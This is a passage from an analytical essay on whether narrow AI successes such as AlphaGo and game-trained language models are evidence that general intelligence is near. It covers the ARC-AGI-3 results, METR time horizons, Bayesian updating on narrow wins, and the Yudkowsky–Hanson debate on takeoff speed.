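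That leaves much to explain, but the explanation needn't be anything like *g*. Language models learn from overlapping text and mostly use the same type of network, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. The paper with 156 models suggests that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

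The pattern may also be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models specifically to reason at length. But the later group has only four models with complete scores, too few to be conclusive. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

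Even a strong general factor among language models would say nothing about AlphaGo, because a correlation belongs to the group of systems in which someone measured it. An invented group of four specialists shows what can happen in a different group:

| | Go | Chess | Protein shapes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Protein program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
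| Weather program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the correlation between any two tests is −1/3. A program that does well at Go is certain to do badly at everything else, because its designers built it only for Go.

People and language models differ from this group because each can at least attempt every test, and whatever makes one better (a quicker brain, or more training on text) tends to help with many tests at once. This is why the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, makes sense for language models. A forecaster can reasonably expect a new language model that is excellent at maths to be good at physics questions too, but can't make a similar prediction about a program built to play Go, however strong it is.

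### Training language models on games

Language models could still resemble AlphaGo in that practice at games might improve them only at games. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that such practice can also improve them at other tasks, though there are reasons to doubt how much.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three simple games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and at the end of the game it received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. Because the player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, the method compared each result with the average for the same side in the same game. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

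The team then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which involves games. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
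| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are *base models*, which have not had the usual training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already been trained further, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

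One explanation for this difference is that a base model often fails to use abilities it already has. It may ignore the question or never state a final answer. Almost any training that rewards a usable answer would then raise its scores. Some of the game results suggest this. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the fixed opponent, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. After training on noughts and crosses alone, the model's win rate at an unpractised dice game rose from 0.2% to 97.6%, though it is hard to see how skill at noughts and crosses would help with dice. Across six games, an ordinary instruction-trained model with no game training did nearly as well (57.6%) as the model trained on all three games (59.5%).

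But the choice of opponent also made a difference, so this can't be the whole explanation. Training against random opponents made the model's performance collapse. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains levelled off. The model went from winning none of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning benchmarks than it did with self-play. A fixed opponent would teach a model to give usable answers just as well as self-play would, so the self-play model must have gained something more from opponents that kept improving.

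The team thinks the model gained habits of reasoning from the games. A poker player may work through the cases ("if I fold, I lose one chip; if I call, I lose two"), and the same habit helps with a maths problem. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the written reasoning, and it found this case-by-case approach in 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These figures show that games and maths involve some of the same habits, but not that the model carried them over from the games.

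Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, tried a similar method, called ViGaL, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes pictures and text. In one game, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and the model has to pick the best and worst next moves. In the other, it is given two pictures of an object and has to work out whether the object has turned by 90° or 180°. The table again gives average scores in per cent.

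| Type of test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Xie and colleagues ran good controls with the snake game and the first three types of test. The untrained model averaged 49.1%, and reinforcement learning on the game raised this to 62.3%. When they rewarded the model for matching random moves instead of good ones, it averaged 49.4%, so the training process alone had almost no effect. Training the model to imitate good answers instead lowered its average to 47.2%.

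But the instructions for the snake game included mathematical hints, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. These hints were a little like maths lessons, and most of the improvement in maths from this game depended on them. The model's maths score rose from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them. Its average still rose to 59.5% without the hints.

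The largest gain, on scenes of blocks, may have little to do with games. Six other models built from the same Qwen model and trained on other reasoning problems scored between 65.1% and 83.4% on the same tests. Training on many kinds of problem seems to bring out this ability. ViGaL's training is unusual in producing the gain without such problems, and it left the model's general visual abilities almost unchanged.

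The trained model's total score on seven Atari games it had not practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. That total combines points from games with very different scoring systems, and 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, its score fell from 9 to 0.

Game training seems to help language models at other tasks more than chess lessons help children, probably because the models had been trained on text about mathematics before they played any games. Reinforcement learning gave them practice in working through problems, which they could apply to subjects covered in pretraining. AlphaGo was trained only on Go, so it had no other subjects to apply its practice to. These experiments support the idea that self-play is a useful part of a general system, but the generality came from pretraining, as it did in the systems of the last section.

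### Games that nobody has practised

Designers can prepare a machine for chess or Go. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that a system has never seen. The aim is to prevent such preparation and to measure learning in Chollet's sense.

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, says that a random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones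 for testing companies' models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026).

The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. Each level's score is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needs and a is the number the system takes, with a cap for systems that beat the human. A system that takes 100 actions where a human takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a system matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

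The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two people finished each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that met this standard. OpenAI later estimated from the records of public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

Language models did extremely badly at first. On the semi-private games, with the same simple set-up for every company's model, the scores were:

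| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of the problem on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record when the record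 grew too long. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and long records summarised instead of cut, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

This is also why GPT-6 Astra has two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the private reasoning and summarises long conversations. These two scores used different reasoning settings, but with both at the highest setting they are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. With reasoning set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness, which suggests that better handling of long records also matters a good deal.

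Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months. The 99.9% seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn these games as well as people do, because the human testers did not lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

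A harness can also contain solutions that people worked out, in which case the score would measure those people's intelligence. With a harness that researchers had designed using a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. By July 2026, a purpose-built agent had reached 100% on the public games, according to its makers' entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses OpenAI's general features for long tasks, which contain no advice about the games.

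Preparation during training is harder to rule out. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. In one trial, Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in those puzzles without being told it. The semi-private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so such preparation is less useful, though it still has some value. If Astra had practised on many similar games, its score would be evidence of a broad skill at puzzle games and weaker evidence of a general ability to learn.

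Astra was at least efficient within the games. At its highest setting with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need many more actions than people. But counting actions leaves out what a system learned beforehand, which Chollet's measure is meant to include. It also leaves out computing costs. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

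Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves it planned. In a further test where it could write and run code, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols in the maze game, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. Unlike AlphaGo, Astra chose its own representation and built its own search, which is closer to what Bensinger thought reasoning about the world requires.

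The games still share most of the properties that make Go easy for a computer, such as a fixed result for each action and a definite way to win. Unlike a Go program, the player has to discover the rules and the goal, but both are fairly simple. For reasons like these, ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

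## Whether success in a narrow domain shows that general intelligence is nearer

Earlier observers were less cautious than ARC Prize is about Astra. They said what a win at chess or Go would mean for general intelligence long before any program played either game well. Programs have since won at both, so we can judge how good that reasoning was.

### What people expected from chess and Go

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Herbert Simon had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 1960 he said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the 1960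 forecast among many similar ones that failed.

Simon predicted a computer chess champion by 1967 and a machine that could do everything by 1980, 13 years later. Chess took forty years instead of ten, but the second forecast was wrong even allowing for that delay. Deep Blue won in 1997, and in 2010, 13 years later, the best chess programs still only played chess.

Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite kind of prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis looked back at this passage after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996. Kasparov won that match, but Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, already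 considered the prediction disproved. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, seen where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it, which Deep Blue could not have done to him. An improved Deep Blue won anyway the following year, which showed that a program could become champion without this ability, valuable as it is.

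Hofstadter later took a different view of chess. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, adding that it doesn't tell us how people play. He had once expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent, but learning how Deep Blue worked gave him a reason to change his mind. Today's language models can discuss poetry at any length, and they could do so while they were still bad at chess.

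Forecasters underestimated how quickly programs would master Go. Specialists had thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away when AlphaGo achieved it, whereas success in chess came about thirty years later than Simon expected. Neither winning program could do anything except play its own game.

### How much a success should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and then a program beats the world champion at some game. To work out her new estimate, she needs to know how likely this success was if AGI is near, and how likely it was if AGI is not. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

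P(near, given success) = P(near) × P(success if near) / P(success)

where P stands for probability, and P(success) counts both the cases in which AGI is near and the cases in which it is not.

Suppose she thought the success had a probability of 0.9 if AGI was near and 0.6 otherwise. Her probability that AGI is near then rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66, or 27%. The win was likely either way, so she learns little from it. But if, like Hofstadter, she believed the game needed general intelligence and put the second figure at only 0.1, the result is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. These numbers are invented, but differences like this explain why two people can draw very different conclusions from the same match.

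Now suppose she finds out how the program works, and it turns out to be a narrow one. To see what this does to her 69%, we have to split her original figures according to the kind of program that wins:

| Outcome | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is not near | Her estimate that AGI is near, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general program wins | 0.78 | 0.01 | 95% |
| A narrow program wins | 0.12 | 0.09 | 25% |
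| No program wins | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3% |

The first two rows add up to 0.9 and 0.1, as before. When she hears only that a program has won, she puts the chance that AGI is near at 69%, and 60 of those percentage points come from the possibility that AGI is near and a general program won. Once she learns that the winner was narrow, she can rule out that possibility, and her estimate falls to 25%. The success surprised her because she had wrongly thought that a narrow method could not win the game.

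She should also be less confident that the next game needs general intelligence. If chess didn't need it, perhaps Go doesn't either, so 0.1 is no longer a sensible figure for Go. Each narrow success therefore makes the next one weaker evidence that general intelligence is nearer.

Failures have to count too. With the milder figures of 0.9 and 0.6, her estimate would fall from 20% to about 6% if no program had won by the time she expected. She starts with a 66% chance of moving to 27% and a 34% chance of moving to 6%, which averages out at 20%. Someone who brings their AGI forecast forward after every success, but never pushes it back when an expected success fails to come, will end up predicting AGI soon whatever happens.

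AlphaGo's win is somewhat stronger evidence that AGI is near than Deep Blue's was, because AlphaGo's method was less narrow. Deep Blue depended on thousands of factors chosen for chess, while AlphaGo's descendants used one training procedure for three board games. If the forecaster thinks a win by a reusable method is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, her estimate rises from 20% to 33%. If she thinks a win by some other method is equally likely either way, her estimate stays at 20%, even if the game is harder. She should therefore look mainly at how a program won. She could have examined AlphaGo's method before the Lee Sedol match, because DeepMind had already published its design.

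### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought that researchers drew conclusions from their successes much too easily. He called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes him describing it as the claim that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

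Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, put the idea first in her own list of fallacies about AI. Her discussion is short, but laid out step by step it runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people often assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI.
2. This assumption relies on a continuum from narrow to general intelligence, along which every advance is a move forward.
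3. An obstacle lies in the way, namely common sense, and success at narrow tasks has not removed it.
4. A success at a narrow task therefore doesn't show that general AI is closer.

The first premise is easy to confirm, since Mitchell found people describing Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps or as steps towards general intelligence. The words people use about machines may be part of the cause. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It seems natural to say that the program is "reading", and then to suppose that it does what human readers do. Mitchell also quotes David Silver's remark that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. Silver was describing a number that the value network calculates,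 but the phrase suggests something like a human player.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a forecaster can learn from a narrow success without believing in any continuum. The forecaster who moved from 20% to 27% assumed only that the success was somewhat more likely if AGI is near. That could be true because both depend on faster computers, even if the program itself doesn't lead to AGI. Dreyfus and Mitchell have a good case against people who think that any improvement brings AGI closer, and against large updates made without looking at the method, but not against small updates.

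The third premise depends on what common sense is. For Mitchell, it includes what infants know about space, time, causes, objects and other people, along with the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies. She wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to give machines common sense. Her evidence was *shortcut learning*, in which a network finds statistical patterns that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. KataGo's misjudgement of rings looks like an example.

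Mitchell also draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts like an adult and very hard to make them perceive and move like a one-year-old. People don't notice how difficult it is to walk down a crowded pavement, because evolution has made them so good at it. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, Mitchell asked for whom. She repeated Marcus's suggestion that charades would be much harder for a machine.

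Moravec's observation helps explain how Hofstadter and Simon went wrong. They judged what chess requires of a machine by what it requires of people. A person who plays chess like Kasparov has a great deal of general intelligence, so it seemed that a machine would need it too. The observation is also a reason to doubt the figure of 0.1 in the arithmetic above for any task that merely seems to need a brilliant mind.

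It is harder to say how well the third premise holds today. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by experimenting, which takes some grasp of objects and causes, but those games took place in small, simple worlds. In her 2022 lecture, Mitchell still listed as a fallacy the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, but both versions of her list predate GPT-4.

### Which steps lead somewhere

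The joke about the monkey works because we already know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon, so it doesn't help anyone judge a new step. Whether something is a first step depends on the destination and on what lies in between. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, mentions early aircraft in a 2021 exchange with Nate Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The first planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to extend that to the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. Someone who had told the joke in 1903 about flying the Atlantic would have been wrong, though they would have been right about flying to the moon, which took rockets.

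Mitchell's own examples show the same difficulty. Deep Blue and Watson contributed little to today's general systems. GPT-3 contributed a lot, since its successors became far more general while keeping its basic design, a large network pretrained on text. People who called all three a step toward general intelligence were right only about GPT-3, and a critic who dismissed all three would have been wrong only about GPT-3, so neither approach distinguishes the systems that lead to more general ones from those that don't.

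One way to judge whether a system is nearer to general intelligence is by the breadth of tasks it can attempt. Given a description or a few examples, GPT-3 could attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for, which Deep Blue and Watson could not do. For this reason, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, an online reply to Mitchell, objects to putting GPT-3 in the same category as a chess program. It supposes that chess-like tasks are about one in 100,000 of the tasks a general intelligence should manage, which would make a chess program 0.001% general, and it puts GPT-3 at 1%. GPT-3 would then be closer to general intelligence than to chess, because it would be a factor of 100 below full generality and a factor of 1,000 above the chess program.

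The percentages are guesses, as the review more or less admits. Counting in factors of ten also assumes that going from 1% to 100% is easier than going from 0.001% to 1%, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. But the review is right that GPT-3 was different, and this was visible at the time. It is also right that chess methods carried over to a class of similar tasks, which is how DeepMind could get from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly. The review nevertheless agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real, because people often take an advance to be less narrow than it is.

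Even a real first step toward general intelligence may not show how far away it is. In 1958 the New York Times reported on the *perceptron*, an early machine with a very simple neural network. The US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself", and be conscious. Mitchell rightly uses this as an early example of overconfidence, but she also describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks. So the Navy had in a sense found a first step, but a forecaster who knew this in 1958 would not have known that useful conversation with a machine was more than sixty years away.

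### The argument from fallen obstacles

Nate Soares drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In his exchange with Carlsmith, he recalled that fifteen years earlier everyone had said AGI was far off because of specific things that AI could not do:

- recognise ordinary images;
- play Go;
- play StarCraft;
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what "it" or "they" refers to takes everyday knowledge;
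- write simple programs.

By 2021 AI could do almost all of these. Soares thought the remaining differences between AI and AGI were "mostly intangibles", such as the ability to program well. He thought that experts can name particular technical hurdles when a technology is very far away, and that AI had left this stage a few years earlier. But he said he wouldn't be shocked if AGI took two years, ten or twenty, and he put the chance of it arriving by 2070 at about 85%.

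Carlsmith objected that there may still be plenty of hurdles for AI even if experts can't name them. People can name the hurdles for a fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics well enough to calculate how much fuel it would need, but nobody understands intelligence that well. He also doubted that the argument was new, since people could have said much the same about AI for decades. Finally, he compared AI with attempts to emulate a human brain on a computer, where he thought we might easily be less than halfway to success despite more than fifty years of impressive progress in neuroscience.

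Soares replied that some of the old hurdles had been stronger evidence that AGI was far off. AI could once search deeper into a game than a person could but could not make practical use of camera images, and he considered this a solid reason to think so. He didn't think any hurdle that people named in 2021 gave as good a reason. He also conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, because he would expect certain kinds of theorem proving only just before AGI.

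The same arithmetic can be applied to Soares's list. Suppose that each of the five successes had a probability of 0.9 if AGI was near and 0.6 if it was not. One success would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 27%. If the five were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability from 20% to about 65%. Soares's argument seems to appeal because several weak clues can add up to strong evidence.

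But the five were far from independent. Large neural networks, trained with much more data and computing power than before, contributed to all of them. Once a forecaster knows that this approach works for images, she should be less surprised when it also works for Go and StarCraft. If a single cause guaranteed all five, they would count as one success and she would stay at 27%. The right answer is somewhere in between. Winograd schemas and programming deserve more weight than the games, because the same language models could do both and much else, whereas AlphaGo and the StarCraft program AlphaStar could each play only one game.

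The claim that only intangible obstacles remained was not quite true even in 2021. Chollet had published ARC, a test with exact scoring rules, in 2019 because he thought machines lacked the ability it measures. People could also have named plenty of physical tasks, such as tidying an unfamiliar house. But later events give Soares more support. In March 2026 the best models failed almost all of ARC-AGI-3, and within six months one model could solve most of it. Critics could still name definite obstacles, but they could not assume those obstacles would last.

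Theorem proving is a more direct test, because Soares committed himself to it in advance. A language model, Gemini Deep Think, has since written proofs at gold-medal standard for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If he had this kind of theorem proving in mind, his concession implies that AGI should follow soon, and it will prove wrong if years pass without AGI. But he didn't say which kinds he meant, so he could still answer that this was not one of them.

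A later essay, *AGI in sight*, makes a much stronger version of the argument. It says its authors could think of no obstacle that would survive more than six months of serious effort. One candidate is storing long-term memories, which was still a severe weakness of leading models in 2025, although it is hard to say how much effort developers had put into it. The essay invites readers to say whether they believe any major obstacles remain, but asks them not to name them. This secrecy may be reasonable if one fears helping developers, but it prevents the public checking that was the best feature of the old lists.

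### Do different domains advance together?

When Soares argued that AGI was close, AI still could not do a huge number of the things people do for a living. Carlsmith noticed that the argument therefore also assumed these abilities would arrive more or less at once instead of one after another. If they do arrive together, success in one domain is good evidence about the others.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared progress across domains using the *time horizon*. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works on them. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

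To estimate the horizon, METR records which tasks a system completes and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR's typical value for β on software tasks is about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

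METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long people take. Where only a system's overall score was available, the researchers assumed β = 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. They handled driving separately. The results describe systems up to about the spring of 2025:

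| Kind of task | Time horizon | Time it took to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by clicking and typing | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's driver-assistance software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

Progress was roughly exponential in all of these domains, and METR found no sign that any had stalled. But the levels differed widely. Systems that could handle an hour of difficult maths had trouble with a minute or two of clicking through menus. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use would need about two years to reach the level maths had already reached. At the rate Tesla's software improved, the same gain would take more than nine years.

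The first two rows probably show similar rates because language models took all of those tests, and a better model tends to improve every score, as it does in studies of how test scores correlate. Tesla's software is a separate system that only drives, and it improved at its own pace. We can't tell from one exception whether this was because the system was separate or because driving is physical. Still, the pattern fits the idea that success in one domain is evidence about another mainly when the same system works in both. AlphaGo only played Go, so its progress could not have shown up in any other row of such a table.

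METR acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Many of the human times are estimates. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to score, which also makes them easier to train for than real work, and researchers may tend to create them for skills that are about to improve. The benchmarks also cover almost none of what is required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

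A time horizon also makes sense only where longer tasks are harder, which was barely true of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also shows how much depends on the task. AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read, yet it often failed at simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes.

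Even within a single domain, an AI system that completes one task may fail another that takes a human expert about as long. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

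The levels in the 2025 comparison are now well out of date. By May 2026, METR's software tasks had become too easy to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was doubtful. For other domains, it still refers readers to the 2025 study. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to continue to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Such differences matter a great deal for a forecast of AGI, because AGI has to do nearly everything. For example, it might need a horizon of 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, in each of two domains. If the horizon in the first is 100 minutes and doubles every four months, it will reach 10,000 minutes in a little over two years. If the horizon in the second is one minute and doubles every twenty months, it will take 22 years. Progress in the first domain would be spectacular throughout those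 two years, but AGI would still be two decades away unless something also sped up progress in the second.

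## What AlphaGo's speed of progress says about how suddenly general intelligence arrives

AlphaGo is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it may be better evidence about how suddenly it will. Even a Go program that is nothing like AGI could show how quickly an AI system can overtake people. That speed matters because governments and companies could learn from weaker systems first if progress were gradual, but not if a system became superhuman at everything within weeks.

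### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson have argued since 2008 about how suddenly general intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", in which one AI system would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. His main reason was that an AI good enough at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version would be better still at making improvements. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

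In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, although he granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". Hanson had thought that AI would depend heavily on accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and played better without it. Hanson had also thought that adapting AI to a new domain would take many components from many companies, so no laboratory could get far ahead alone. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and came from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program improving itself.

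Yudkowsky lost money betting against such fast progress, and he concluded that reality was more extreme than his own position.

He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He replied that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who still expected slow progress would have to assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast-thinking AI could not discover quickly or learn from people. He wanted them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

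The argument mixes up how fast a system trains with how fast researchers develop it. AlphaGo Zero took three days to train past the version that beat Lee Sedol, but DeepMind's researchers had taken years to design it. How suddenly general intelligence arrives depends on the gap in ability between one finished system and the next. That gap was large in Go, where the first AlphaGo was about 960 rating points above the best earlier program, enough to win roughly 249 games in 250.

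The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, thinks that gap was large because few people had tried to build a better Go program. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that AlphaGo mostly added neural networks to existing Go algorithms in the obvious way. Neural networks had been worse than traditional methods at Go until about two years earlier, and there was little money in a better Go program. A well-funded laboratory could therefore take several steps at once, whereas in a crowded field competitors would already have taken most of them.

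### Hanson's replies

Hanson had answered a similar claim in 2016, after AlphaGo's first successes. He wrote that a small team working in secret can greatly improve a single product, but a nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of a huge number of teams. A near-human AGI would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than to a product's. A Go program has the range of an ordinary product, so sudden improvement in such a program is normal.

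Statistics supports the part about averaging. Suppose each product's yearly improvement typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points. If 10,000 products improve independently, their overall improvement typically varies by only 30/√10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. But if one discovery improved thousands of products at once, they would not be improving independently, and overall improvement would jump too. Hanson accepted that this was possible in principle but saw no sign that AI discoveries were unusually broad. He suggested that Yudkowsky's side collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI produced larger and more general gains.

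In 2017 he added that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and methods for sorting lists. None of them had brought AGI close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was the last, or nearly the last, one needed. Most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He thought AI progress, averaged over all domains, had been slow enough that human-level AGI might take centuries.

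The comparison to a new sorting method slightly understates what AlphaGo Zero achieved. A new sorting method adds to the existing tools, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training loop replaced several of them, including Go-specific inputs and separate training on human games. It made one kind of program simpler as well as stronger. Hanson could still correctly say that this had happened only in board games. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and no artificial ones existed in 2017.

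### Is general intelligence a single invention?

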